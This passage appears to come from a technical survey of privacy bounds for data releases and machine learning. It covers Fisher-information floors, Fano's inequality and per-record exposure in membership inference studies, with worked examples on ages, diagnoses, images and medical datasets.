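$$E\left[\frac{\lVert\hat x-x\rVert^2}{d}\right]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{E[\mathrm{dFIL}(x)]+\operatorname{tr}(J(\pi))/d}.$$

They interpret dFIL as a measure of how much easier the release makes reconstruction, compared with guessing from the prior alone.

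In the test with lists of Gaussian numbers, where an attacker with a prior had got below the unbiased floor, the prior's information is exactly 1/0.05² = 400 per number. Neither attacker got below the new floor. The new floor almost coincided with the unbiased floor when there was little noise, and levelled off at 0.0025, the error of always guessing zero, when there was heavy noise.

For photographs, nobody can write down π, so the holder has to estimate its Fisher information from examples. The usual method is score matching, which trains a function s(x) to approximate π′(x)/π(x). The obvious goal is to minimise the average of (s − π′/π)², but that requires the unknown π. Expanding the square and integrating by parts turns the goal, up to a constant, into

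$$E\big[s(x)^2+2\,s'(x)\big],$$

which the holder can compute from sample images alone. The average of s² over the samples then estimates J(π). Crafts and colleagues prove limits on the error of such estimates, both for simple models and for neural networks. *Learned Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bound for Unknown Measurement Models Using Score Neural Networks* (2025) uses a second network to learn the information in the observation as well. A data holder rarely needs that, since they chose the noise themselves.

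Maeng and colleagues tested the estimated bound on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first blurred the images by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel, to satisfy the edge condition and make score matching stable. With a blur of standard deviation 0.25, the bound held against both the unbiased search and the trained neural network. On CIFAR-10 with a blur of 0.01, an attack beat the bound when the unbiased floor was around 0.001.

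They suspect that score matching failed. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and with little blur the density changes very sharply at its boundary. Maeng and colleagues warn in the preprint version that an estimated prior can understate what an attacker knows, which makes the floor too high and overstates the privacy protection. They recommend treating the bound as a guideline when it is not exact.

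The blur also means that the floor applies to the error in recovering the blurred image, not the original photograph. If the blur has a standard deviation of 0.25, an attacker who recovered the original perfectly would still have an MSE of 0.0625 per pixel against the blurred image. A floor of 0.0625 or less therefore does not rule out perfect recovery of the original. Since adding blur raises the floor, a holder who overlooks this could mistake the effect of the blur for privacy.

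Maeng and colleagues also used dFIL to set the noise in split inference, where a device runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 92.7% accurate without noise. When they split it in the middle and set dFIL to 0.1, adding noise alone cut its accuracy to 22.1%. Training the network with the noise present, compressing the embedding and penalising sensitive encodings raised it to 91.4%.

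At that setting the unbiased floor is 10, far more than the error of guessing each pixel's average, so the floor for every attacker comes almost entirely from the prior. An attacker with a high pixel error can also still learn other things about an image. Maeng and colleagues used a diffusion model to attack one noised image with an unbiased floor of 49.5, and it produced a different model of white car against the same red background.

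### Averaging before or after inverting

dFIL averages the information over all directions before taking the inverse. This loses a lot when a release reveals some directions clearly and hides others. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, instead invert the whole matrix and then average:

$$E\left[\frac{\lVert\hat x-x\rVert^2}{d}\right]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr}\Big(\big(E[I(x)]+J(\pi)\big)^{-1}\Big).$$

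Suppose a record has two directions, and the release carries information of 100 about the first and 0.01 about the second. The prior information is 1 in each direction, so a blind guess has an MSE of 1. Adding the prior gives totals of 101 and 1.01, whose inverses are 0.0099 and 0.99, and the average of the inverses is 0.50. The older formula averages the totals first, to about 51, and then inverts, which gives 0.02. A data holder relying on that figure would conclude that the attacker recovers nearly everything, even though the second direction is almost as well hidden as before the release.

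The average of the inverses is never smaller than the inverse of the average, and the two are equal only when the total information is the same in every direction. Hwang and colleagues take their version of this matrix inequality from an earlier paper. Their contribution is to show how much it matters for embeddings.

The clinic that publishes 52 noised weekly weights for each patient is a more realistic case. The table assumes Gaussian weights with the same spread and the same two kinds of noise as before.

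| Noise on the 52 weights | Floor from η, unbiased attackers | Floor from dFIL, every attacker | Floor from the full matrix | Best attacker's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent each week | 15 kg | 1.0 kg | 2.3 kg | 2.3 kg |
| Correlated in the same way as the weights | 1 kg | 0.7 kg | 10.6 kg | 10.6 kg |

Only the full matrix gives the right error for either release or ranks the two correctly. The lower bound from dFIL is valid for both but ranks them in the wrong order, because its average mostly reflects the weekly changes, which the prior already determines to about 1 kg.

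These exact matches depend on Gaussian data and a known pattern of correlation. For photographs, Hwang and colleagues estimate the prior's Fisher information with a publicly available diffusion model, since such models learn the score at each noise level. A prior's Fisher information can never be less than the inverse of its covariance, so they check the estimate for directions in which it falls below that limit, which must be errors. Their estimate fell below the limit much less often, and by less, than the earlier method's. Passing this check does not prove that an estimate is right, because the true value may be much larger than the limit. For the same reason, a holder should not simply assume that the data are Gaussian. Of all priors with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the least information and so gives the highest floor.

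### No noise at all, and distances that match perception

Some releases protect people by leaving information out rather than adding noise, such as the exact average age of a couple. As the noise vanishes, every version of the bound so far falls to zero except in directions that the release ignores entirely. Hwang and colleagues keep only those directions and apply the prior to them. For the couple, the ignored direction is the difference between the partners' ages. If the ages were independent, each with a standard deviation of 20 years, the lower bound on an attacker's error would be 14.1 years per person, and an attacker who guessed the published average for both partners would achieve it. But couples tend to be close in age. If their age differences have a standard deviation of four years, the bound drops to two years.

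This version counts a direction as ignored only if the encoder ignores it for every input. A neural network that discards different details of different photographs may have no such direction, and then the floor is zero however hard the network is to invert. Hwang and colleagues also have to choose a cutoff below which a measured sensitivity counts as zero. A cutoff of 0.0001 of the largest value gave useful floors that no attack beat. A cutoff of 0.01 gave floors that attacks did beat, while a cutoff of exactly zero was always safe but very loose. If a holder picks the cutoff by trying attacks, the guarantee again depends on which attacks are known.

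Their remaining extension replaces pixel error with any distance defined by a smooth function of the input. The main example is LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in a trained neural network. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel error does. The floor is high when the encoder discards the directions to which LPIPS is most sensitive. If the encoder keeps those directions, only noise can protect them.

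Hwang and colleagues tested the bounds on Gaussian data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with linear encoders and with networks split at three depths. On Gaussian data with linear encoders, the error of the best possible attack exactly equalled the pixel-error floor. On images, neither an optimisation attack that used the diffusion model as its prior nor a trained network got below any of the floors. The pixel-error floors were reasonably close to the attacks' errors for linear encoders but loose for deep, trained ones, which could mean that either the bound or the attacks are weak there. The LPIPS floors were valid but nearly flat for encoders that compress the image, so they are little help in judging which of two such encoders is safer. In most settings, the image results are averages over only 16 test images.

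They also propose a score, the ratio to ceiling, that is easier to compare across datasets. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the floor without any release to the floor with it. For the age table it is ln(400/277) = 0.37, and a release that reveals nothing scores zero. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions were mostly meaningless below about 0.01, but on MNIST some digits remained recognisable at 0.005. Hwang and colleagues explain this by averaging all the training images of each digit. The average 7 looks much like any particular 7, so the 3.3 bits a server needs to classify the digit are already enough for an attacker to produce a good likeness of the image.

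### Designing noise for shared gradients

A holder can also use the inequality to decide where to put noise. Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024), in *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, do this for devices that train a model together by sending gradients to a server. Their floor on the attacker's error combines the trace of the release's average Fisher information with the largest eigenvalue of the prior's information matrix. (Their proof uses the smallest eigenvalue, which would make the floor too high, but the design of the noise does not depend on this term.)

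The privacy leakage from each gradient entry is the entry's squared sensitivity to the private data divided by the noise variance, and the harm to training is the entry's squared size multiplied by that variance. For a fixed total harm to training, the lower bound on an attacker's error is highest when the variance on each entry is proportional to its sensitivity divided by its size. DP-SGD instead adds noise of the same variance to every entry. A related defence sets some entries to zero, choosing them by a similar ratio.

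Chen and colleagues tested both defences against one strong reconstruction attack. On MNIST, setting 80% of entries to zero by their rule gave about the same protection as setting 90% to zero by the ordinary method. Their noise protected images about as well as DP-SGD's at the same overall scale. The model learned faster with their method in both comparisons. The CIFAR-10 results also favoured their methods, although the attack failed at noise scales above 0.001.

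Chen and colleagues' theorem averages the sensitivities over the whole population, but this takes too much computation, so in practice they calculate the noise levels from the private batch itself. The amount of noise then depends on the data it is supposed to hide, and an attacker can learn something from how noisy each entry is. The Fisher information in their lower bound accounts only for the shift in the gradient, so the bound is not guaranteed for this version. They also acknowledge that the bound is not tight and that their algorithm takes a lot of computation.

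## Attributes that are yes-or-no or fall into categories

The bounds so far limit how closely an attacker can estimate quantities such as age, weight and pixel brightness. Much of what people want to hide is yes-or-no or categorical, such as whether a patient has a disease, which of three variants of a gene they carry, or their marital status. The Cramér–Rao formula still produces a number for such attributes, but the number can look reassuring even when the attribute is easy to guess.

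### Slopes and squared errors

Fisher information describes the effect of a slight change in the private value, but a diagnosis cannot change slightly. If a hospital records a disease as 0 for no and 1 for yes, it can still calculate a slope at 0 because its formulas accept any number, and Hannun and colleagues calculated such slopes for gene variants and marital status. But the slope describes records with values such as 0.01, which no patient can have. The van Trees inequality doesn't help either, because it needs a prior with a smooth density, and a yes-or-no attribute has all its probability at two points.

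Squared error is also the wrong score, because it depends on how the categories are numbered. If the holder codes single as 0, married as 1, divorced as 2 and widowed as 3, guessing "widowed" for a single person counts as nine times as bad as guessing "married". Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, score each guess as right or wrong, which suits attributes like gender, race and marital status. They point out that this works badly for age, because a guess of 50 for a 49-year-old counts as wrong, just as a guess of 40 does, and suggest grouping ages into ranges. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* similarly holds that limits on the chance of a near-exact guess suit secrets that do harm only when someone recovers them almost exactly, while an average error suits photographs, where partial recovery is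 harmful too.

### One attribute coded 0 or 1

Suppose half the people in a dataset have a disease. The data holder codes each person's status as 0 or 1, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 1, and publishes the result. The Fisher information is 1, so by the Cramér–Rao bound any unbiased estimate of a person's status has a standard deviation of at least 1, as large as the difference between having the disease and not having it.

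An attacker can guess "yes" whenever the published number is above one half. The guess is right unless the noise pushes the number across the midpoint, which is half a standard deviation away, so the attacker is right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With σ = 2, the floor rises to 2 and the attacker is right 60% of the time.

This attacker is biased, because their average answer is 0.31 for people without the disease and 0.69 for people with it, rather than 0 and 1. Any rule that answers only 0 or 1 is biased unless it never makes a mistake, because its errors are always too high when the true value is 0 and too low when it is 1. The Cramér–Rao bound assumes an unbiased attacker, so it doesn't apply to any attacker who guesses a category and is sometimes wrong.

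### Comparing two separate values

Hammersley in 1950, and Chapman and Robbins in 1951, found a bound that needs no derivative. Take two possible private values, θ and θ + h, and let r(y) be the probability of the release y under θ + h divided by its probability under θ. If a guessing rule g is unbiased at both values, then averaging over the noise at θ gives

$$E_\theta\big[(g-\theta)(r-1)\big]=E_{\theta+h}[g]-E_\theta[g]=h .$$

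The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into

$$\operatorname{Var}_\theta(g)\ge\frac{h^2}{E_\theta\big[(r-1)^2\big]} .$$

For Gaussian noise the denominator is e^(h²/σ²) − 1, so for an attribute coded 0 or 1 the variance is at least 1/(e^(1/σ²) − 1). As h shrinks to zero, the formula becomes the Cramér–Rao bound. For a quantity such as age, the holder may choose the h that gives the strongest bound, which with Gaussian noise is the limit at zero. For a yes-or-no attribute, h can only be 1 or −1, and both give the same weaker bound.

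| Noise σ | Cramér–Rao floor | Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins floor | Typical error of the threshold attack | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 69% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.88 | 0.63 | 60% |

If the attribute can only be 0 or 1, the Cramér–Rao floor is too high even for unbiased attackers. At σ = 1, the rule g = (r − 1)/(e − 1) averages exactly 0 for people without the disease and 1 for people with it. Its standard deviation for people without the disease is 0.76, which is below the Cramér–Rao floor. The Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins floor holds for this rule, but it applies only to unbiased rules. In the two noisier rows, the threshold attack's error is below both floors.

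Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds*, applied this bound to image classifiers. They added Gaussian noise to the features, which are the numbers a network computes just before its final classification step, and asked how well an unbiased attacker could reconstruct the image. Any change to the image gives a valid lower limit on the attacker's error, and computing that limit takes a single run of the network. The method also works for networks that are not differentiable everywhere, such as those that use ReLU. Finding a change that gives a high limit is difficult, because it has to alter the image a lot and the features very little.

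| Images and network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | What the floors guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected network | 97.9% | 95.1% | Sizeable errors, but rounding pixels to black or white removes most of them |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 70% | 50% | Close to ruling out decent reconstructions |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 57% | 54% | Practically nothing |
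| ImageNet, Swin-T | 64% | 54% | Practically nothing |

The only encouraging result, on CIFAR-10, came with a 20-point drop in accuracy. The MNIST result is another case of the yes-or-no problem, because almost every MNIST pixel is nearly black or nearly white. If an unbiased estimate of such a pixel has Gaussian errors with a typical size of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, rounding it gives the right colour about 95% of the time.

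These tests provide little evidence of how the bound performs for widely separated values. Chaudhuri and colleagues used changes that moved the features by 1/1,000 to 1/200 of a noise standard deviation, so their floors were nearly equal to the Cramér–Rao floors. They conclude that a holder should combine the method with cruder protections, such as releasing fewer features. In all four tests, the network released at least as many features as there were numbers in the image.

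### The chance of naming the right category

Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits the chance of a correct guess directly. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An even yes-or-no question has an entropy of one bit, and a question with M equally likely answers has log₂ M bits. A release removes some of this uncertainty, and the average amount it removes is the mutual information I. If the attacker names the wrong category with probability t, then

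$$H-I\;\le\;h(t)+t\log_2(M-1),$$

where H is the entropy before the release and h(t) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability t. The left side is the uncertainty that remains after the release. The right side is the most that could remain for someone who has the attacker's guess, since they would need to learn only whether it is wrong and, if so, which of the other M − 1 categories is right. The inequality covers every attacker, biased or not.

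For the disease with σ = 1, the release removes about 0.16 bits of the attacker's one bit of uncertainty. The attacker's error rate t must therefore satisfy h(t) ≥ 0.84, so the attacker is right at most 73% of the time. The best attack is right 69% of the time.

Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi measure the result as an advantage over the best guess without the release. If the most common category has probability p*, the advantage is

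$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct}]-p^*}{1-p^*} .$$

One test of the limit used the model that predicts warfarin doses, with the gene variant as the secret. The three variants, CC, CT and TT, have frequencies of 36.7%, 33.9% and 29.4%, so an attacker who always answers CC is right 36.7% of the time. When the holder added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each model weight, the limit on the advantage was close to 0.1, so an attacker could guess correctly at most about 43% of the time. The model's predictions got only moderately worse, and all three attacks tested stayed below the limit. Under heavy noise, the two attacks that ignored how common each variant is did worse than always answering CC.

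The same amount of information helps an attacker less when an attribute has more possible values. If there are M equally likely categories and the attacker gets I bits of information, Fano's inequality limits the probability of a correct guess to (I + 1)/log₂ M. A random ten-digit number has about 33 bits of entropy, so an attacker who gets three bits can guess it correctly at most about 12% of the time, although three bits would be more than enough to settle a yes-or-no question.

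The holder needs to know the category frequencies and the mutual information. For Gaussian noise, a simulation can estimate the mutual information. Differential privacy also limits the mutual information, which gives a limit on correct guesses without a simulation.

### What Fisher information can still prove

A small η does limit attacks on a yes-or-no attribute, provided it is small everywhere between the two values. Imagine the private value moving gradually from 0 to 1, or along any other path of length D, and let p_t be the probability density of the release when the value has moved a distance t. The total variation distance between the releases at the two ends is half the total difference between their densities:

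$$\frac12\int|p_D-p_0|\,dy\;\le\;\frac12\int_0^D\!\!\int\left|\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t}\right|dy\,dt\;\le\;\frac12\int_0^D\!\sqrt{I(t)}\,dt\;\le\;\frac{\eta D}{2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the total change cannot exceed the sum of the changes along the way. The second holds because the inner integral is the average size of the score, which cannot exceed the square root of the score's average square, and that average square is the Fisher information I(t). The last requires η to be an upper limit at every point on the path. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Sketching the Schatten Norms* (2026), which studies how far one can compress a matrix and still estimate its size, proves the step from Fisher information to total variation.

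If both values are equally likely, the best possible test picks the right one with probability (1 + total variation)/2. The total variation distance therefore equals the attacker's advantage as Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi define it, and it is at most ηD/2. For the disease with σ = 1, η and D are both 1, so the advantage is at most 0.5 and the attacker is right at most 75% of the time. With σ = 2, the limit is 62.5%. Once ηD reaches 2, the limit is 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees any privacy.

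The limit is sharper when the noise is Gaussian. The average releases at the two ends are at most ηD noise standard deviations apart, so the attacker is right with probability at most Φ(ηD/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. For the disease, this gives 69% and 60%. Both limits hold for biased attackers, unlike the Cramér–Rao floor.

But η measured only at the real record does not prove this. Suppose a clinic publishes the number of patients with a disease, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its software computes the count by summing the squares of the 0s and 1s. Squaring does not change the real records, but the slope of x² is 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. The formula therefore gives a patient without the disease an η of 0 and an infinite floor, and a patient with the disease an η of 2 and a floor of 0.5. An informed adversary is right about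 either patient 69% of the time, the same as without squaring. Integrating η along the path from 0 to 1 gives the same 75% limit on the adversary's accuracy for both ways of computing the count.

Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, encountered the same problem with Rényi divergence, the quantity that Rényi differential privacy limits. For a small change Δ in the private value, the divergence of order α is approximately αI(θ)Δ²/2. For larger changes, they show by counterexample that pointwise comparisons of Fisher information fail in general, and they identify a flaw in a 2006 proof that claimed otherwise. Their bound uses the highest Fisher information anywhere between the two values, together with a cruder limit on the divergence. With it, they prove that unlimited synthetic records from a noised linear model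 can reveal less than the model itself, although the benefit disappears as the model's weights grow.

When an attribute has only a few possible values, a holder who adds noise to the trained weights can avoid the path by refitting the model for each value and measuring how many noise standard deviations separate the results. Hannun and colleagues' stronger attacker also refits the model for each value. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi did both the refitting and the measurement for the three gene variants.

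A low limit on an attacker's advantage can still be a poor privacy guarantee. *Privacy and Statistical Risk* (2014) warns that limiting only how well an attacker can tell two datasets apart may not be satisfactory. For example, a data holder could choose one of 1,000 people at random and publish that person's record without noise. The attacker's advantage against any given person would be only 0.001, but one person would lose all privacy.

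### What the attacker could have guessed anyway

An attacker may be right about someone without learning anything from that person's record. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives an example in which an attack on a table of professions predicts sex with 98% accuracy. If the targets are construction workers and 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker can reach that accuracy by always answering "male". An attack's accuracy should therefore be compared with that of the best prediction someone could make from everyone else's data.

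This comparison can change a study's conclusion. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a warfarin model and compared their success with guessing from the frequency of each gene variant alone. Francis and Wagner point out that the study also ran the attack on patients whose records were not in the training data. The attack's precision was 22% better than guessing from the frequencies but only 3% better than its own precision on those patients, so most of its success came from relationships that hold for any patient. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi define their baseline to include what the attacker knows about the target's other attributes, but their warfarin test used only the overall frequencies. That baseline is too low if the other attributes help predict the variant.

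The Census Bureau had a similar problem with its attack on the 2010 census. Abowd argued in 2021 that an attacker could infer people's race and ethnicity from the published tables with worrying success. Francis showed in 2022 that assuming everyone on a block belonged to the block's majority group worked even better. In a revised analysis in 2023, Abowd and colleagues excluded the people who did belong to their block's majority group and found that an attacker could still predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population.

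That last result shows why overall accuracy can also understate the risk. Suppose only 10% of people have the disease in the earlier example, with σ = 1. Always answering "no" is right 90% of the time, and the best use of the release raises this to only 90.1%. But an attacker who claims that a person has the disease only when the published number is above 4 is right about 83% of the time. This happens for only 16 people in every 100,000.

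Francis and Wagner therefore measure both precision, the share of the attacker's claims that are correct, and recall, the share of targets about whom the attacker makes a claim. Each prediction has a confidence score, and their measure combines precision and recall at different confidence thresholds. They also use a stronger baseline. Earlier studies removed the target, anonymised the remaining data and reran the same attack. Francis and Wagner remove the target but leave the other records unaltered, and allow any prediction method. On moderately anonymised data, over 25% of the attacks were a risk by their measure but safe by the earlier approach.

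η partly avoids the baseline problem, because it measures the effect of changing one person's record while every other record stays the same. A construction worker's sex can have a small η even though anyone could guess it. The limits on telling two values apart also translate easily into gains over a baseline. For a yes-or-no attribute, the release can raise the share of correct guesses by at most the total variation distance times the probability of the rarer answer. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the gain is therefore never more than 0.01 percentage points, although, as with the 16 people above, a small gain in accuracy can include a few confident and correct claims.

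### Secrets about a whole dataset

Some secrets describe a whole dataset rather than any individual. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cloud provider that shares performance records but wants to hide what proportion of its servers are of each type. Differential privacy is not designed to protect such a secret, because it limits the influence of a single record, and zero-mean noise still allows an unbiased estimate of the overall mean.

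A Cramér–Rao floor for individuals has the same gap. The noised mean of 1,000 ages has a floor of 100 years for one person's age, but only 0.1 years for the mean. A holder who wants to hide the mean has to treat it as the private value and add much more noise. Lin and colleagues instead limit the probability that an attacker guesses the secret to within a chosen tolerance. Their method groups the possible data distributions into bins and releases only a representative of the bin that contains the actual distribution. The width of the bins determines how much the attacker can learn.

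## What an average error can hide

An error floor bounds only the average error, which can be large even when one person or one attribute is badly exposed. Fisher information averages over the random draws of the noise. dFIL also averages over the attributes in a record, and the van Trees inequality averages over a population.

### One person picked at random

Suppose a data holder has the ages of 10,000 people. It picks one person at random and publishes that person's name, along with their age plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one year.

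Suppose a data holder picks one of 10,000 people at random and releases that person's name and age, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation one year added to the age. The release carries Fisher information 1 about your age if you are picked and none if you are not. The average is 1/10,000, so the Cramér–Rao bound on the standard deviation of any unbiased estimate is 100 years for everyone. But the release always exposes the age of the person picked to within about a year.

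The Cramér–Rao floor is correct because an unbiased attacker has to make up for the 9,999 out of 10,000 draws in which they learn nothing about a given person. One unbiased rule guesses 40 for everyone the holder did not pick. For the person picked, it guesses 40 plus 10,000 times the gap between the published age and 40, so a published age of 52 becomes a guess of 120,040. A real attacker would just read the published age. The van Trees floor, which covers every attacker, doesn't reveal the problem either. It is 19.6 years because one accurate guess barely changes the average over 10,000 people.

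The holder can avoid this mistake by calculating the information after the draw, which gives 1 for the chosen person and 0 for everyone else. The same question arises for DP-SGD, because Guo and colleagues average the information over the random choice of training batches. In a run of 10,000 steps that each use 1% of the data, nearly everyone takes part between 80 and 120 times, so the average describes them fairly well. In a run of 100 such steps, about 37% of people never take part and 8% take part three or more times.

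Publishing one random record also satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000. Changing your age matters only if the holder picks your record, so it cannot change the probability of any set of outputs by more than 1/10,000. The guarantee would be the same if the holder published the exact age without noise. Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, uses this kind of example to argue for keeping δ far below one divided by the number of people. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call values of δ near that level "very dangerous".

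A smaller δ makes the disclosure of a person's record rarer but no less severe. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the data holder could still publish a random person's record in 1% of releases.

Canonne adds that the algorithms people use in practice, such as those with Gaussian noise, do not fail this way. Rényi differential privacy rules out such failures. For the random pick, the divergence of order 2 between a person aged 20 and the same person aged 80 is about 3,590, which no holder would accept. The divergence is also an average over the noise, but one very large probability ratio dominates it.

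### One exposed attribute among a hundred

Suppose a medical record has 100 attributes, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across the population. A release carries information of 0.01 about each of 99 attributes and 100 about the last, which might be the amount of a virus in the patient's blood. An unbiased attacker's error can be as low as 0.1 for that attribute but must be at least 10 for each of the others.

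| Measure | Typical error per attribute |
|---|---|
| Blind guess, without the release | 1 |
| dFIL floor for unbiased attackers | 1.0 |
| Average of the 100 separate floors | 9.9 |
| Full-matrix floor for every attacker, with a Gaussian prior | 0.99 |
| Floor from the largest eigenvalue, 1/η | 0.1 |

The dFIL floor happens to equal the error of a blind guess, which makes the release look harmless. More accurate averages also hide the danger. The full-matrix bound of Hwang and colleagues correctly shows that an attacker's average error hardly falls, because the attacker learns almost nothing about 99 of the attributes.

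Only the floor based on η shows that the attribute is exposed. But, as with the clinic's weekly weights, the most exposed combination of values may not matter to anyone. If the holder knows which attributes are sensitive, it can check the floor for each one separately.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* lets the data holder measure error on a chosen region, colour channel or attribute of a photograph. The limit on what training reveals stays the same, so the holder recalculates only how hard the chosen part is to guess from prior knowledge alone. But the holder must decide what is sensitive without looking at the protected data.

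### Outliers in a population

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* expresses its guarantee as the attacker's root-mean-square error divided by that of the best blind guess. A guaranteed ratio of 0.95 is about 0.90 in squared error. If everyone is equally hard to guess blind, an attacker could therefore reconstruct almost 10% of people perfectly and learn nothing about the rest without violating the guarantee. DP-SGD limits the influence of every record, so it is unlikely to produce such a split, but the ratio alone does not rule one out.

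A low average Fisher information limits how many people a release can expose. If the average over 10,000 people is 1/900, at most 11 of them can have a Fisher information of 1 or more, the level an unbiased attacker needs to estimate an age to within a year. But 11 people may be too many, and the average does not identify them.

Even separate error figures for each person can fail to show an outlier's exposure. *Bayesian Differential Privacy for Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a small town in which one resident earns far more than the others. Suppose 999 residents earn about $50,000 each and one earns $50 million, and the town publishes its mean income with Gaussian noise of $500. An informed adversary's error has a floor of $500,000 for every resident, which is ten times an ordinary resident's income but 1% of the richest resident's. The richest resident raises the mean from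 about $50,000 to about $100,000, an increase of 100 noise standard deviations, so anyone who knows roughly what the others earn can tell that a very rich person lives there.

The holder can show the difference by using the logarithm of income as the private value. The floor is then a proportional error of about 1% for the richest resident and 1,000% for the others.

### Which records are most exposed

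Most of the recent evidence comes from membership inference, which tests whether an attacker can tell that someone's record was in the training data, not whether they can reconstruct it. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) attacked models trained on seven medical datasets, including one of 377,110 chest X-rays. Attacks on some patients were near-perfect even where the attack's overall performance was close to random guessing. Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning." Larger models exposed more patients, and underrepresented groups, defined by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging method, were disproportionately exposed.

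Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, ran a similar audit on chest X-ray classifiers. Each consists of a large pretrained network, the encoder, and a small classifier trained on its embeddings. They trained 200 copies of each classifier on random halves of 10,500 patients, then measured how well an attacker could distinguish the copies trained on a given patient from the rest. They scored the attack by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The table gives their results on the CheXpert dataset, without any privacy noise.

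| Encoder and classifier | Attack AUC overall | Patients with an AUC of at least 0.9 | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.568 | 0.0% | 0.733 |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.694 | 1.4% | 0.772 |
| BiomedCLIP, neural network | 0.698 | 2.9% | 0.731 |
| RAD-DINO, neural network | 0.907 | 59.6% | 0.766 |

The two middle rows have almost the same overall score, but the second has about 300 highly exposed patients and the first has about 150. The most accurate diagnostic model is far from the leakiest. RAD-DINO's results may overstate the risk from other encoders because its pretraining data included CheXpert.

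Askari and Golnari found that classifier size, training length, the choice of encoder and how unusual a patient is explain the leakage, while how strongly the embeddings encode a patient's sex, race or age explains almost none of it. This is consistent with the finding that underrepresented groups are more exposed. According to Askari and Golnari, Knolle and colleagues observed that group size partly explains this greater exposure, and people in small groups tend to have fewer similar records around them.

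*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that the CIFAR-10 images that were easiest to detect were mostly noisy, unclear or atypical, such as a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a blue sky. In Hannun and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, small planes against blue sky had some of the lowest values of η. Their model only had to separate planes from cars, and empty sky is typical of a plane but probably misleading for a bird. So whether a record is an outlier depends on the task as well as the data.

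### The objection to protecting all but "just a few"

Some privacy methods protect most people in a dataset, and their defenders say that these methods compromise "just a few". Dwork and Roth object that outliers may be the people who need privacy most. They do not dismiss the approach, though, and call it a social judgement about harms and benefits. They note that a data holder who accepts it could publish a few randomly chosen records from a single dataset in full, and they offer differential privacy as an alternative for those who reject it.

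Each person's risk depends on how the exposed few are selected. When the holder picks a record at random, everyone faces the same small risk beforehand. In the small town, the richest resident is exposed every time and the ordinary residents never are.

*Random Differential Privacy* (Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2011) gives a formal definition closer to the "just a few" view. It requires that adding a record drawn at random from the population has little effect on the release, whereas ordinary differential privacy requires this for any possible record. The new definition allows much more accurate histograms, but Hall and colleagues call it a "radical weakening" of the ordinary guarantee. It gives little protection to records unlike those usually found in the population.

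*Bayesian Differential Privacy for Machine Learning* defends a relaxation of differential privacy on the grounds that hiding outliers makes results less accurate. In the small town, noise large enough to give the richest resident ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵ would have a standard deviation of about $240,000, which would make the published mean useless because the true mean is only $100,000. The town could instead count every income above $150,000 as $150,000. Noise with a standard deviation of about $730 would then be enough, but the published mean would be about $50,000, which is close to a typical resident's income but understates the town's total income by about half.

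The case against giving unusual people less privacy is strongest in medicine. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020) argues that doing this to patients is not an option, because it could worsen existing biases against minorities and increase their mistrust of medical institutions.

Fisher information also supports a "just a few" claim. Guo and colleagues say that their accounting helps explain why private training leaks little about the vast majority of records even when ε is large. The best reply to the objection is that the holder can identify the exceptions from per-record Fisher information, but not from a single ε. The holder can then add noise, remove those records or decide not to release the model. This advantage only protects people if the holder acts on it, and the small-town example shows that per-record Fisher information can miss someone when the holder measures the private value on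 the wrong scale.

### Differential privacy's own figures for each person

Differential privacy can also give each person a separate figure. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) fixes one dataset and one person, and applies the usual inequality only to that dataset with and without that person. For Gaussian noise, Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, give the standard formula

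$$\varepsilon_i\le\frac{\alpha_i}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)},$$

where α_i is the distance the released statistic moves when the holder removes person i. Wu (2021), in *Approximate Differential Privacy*, proves a close variant for ε up to 1, and for very large values the formula understates the loss.

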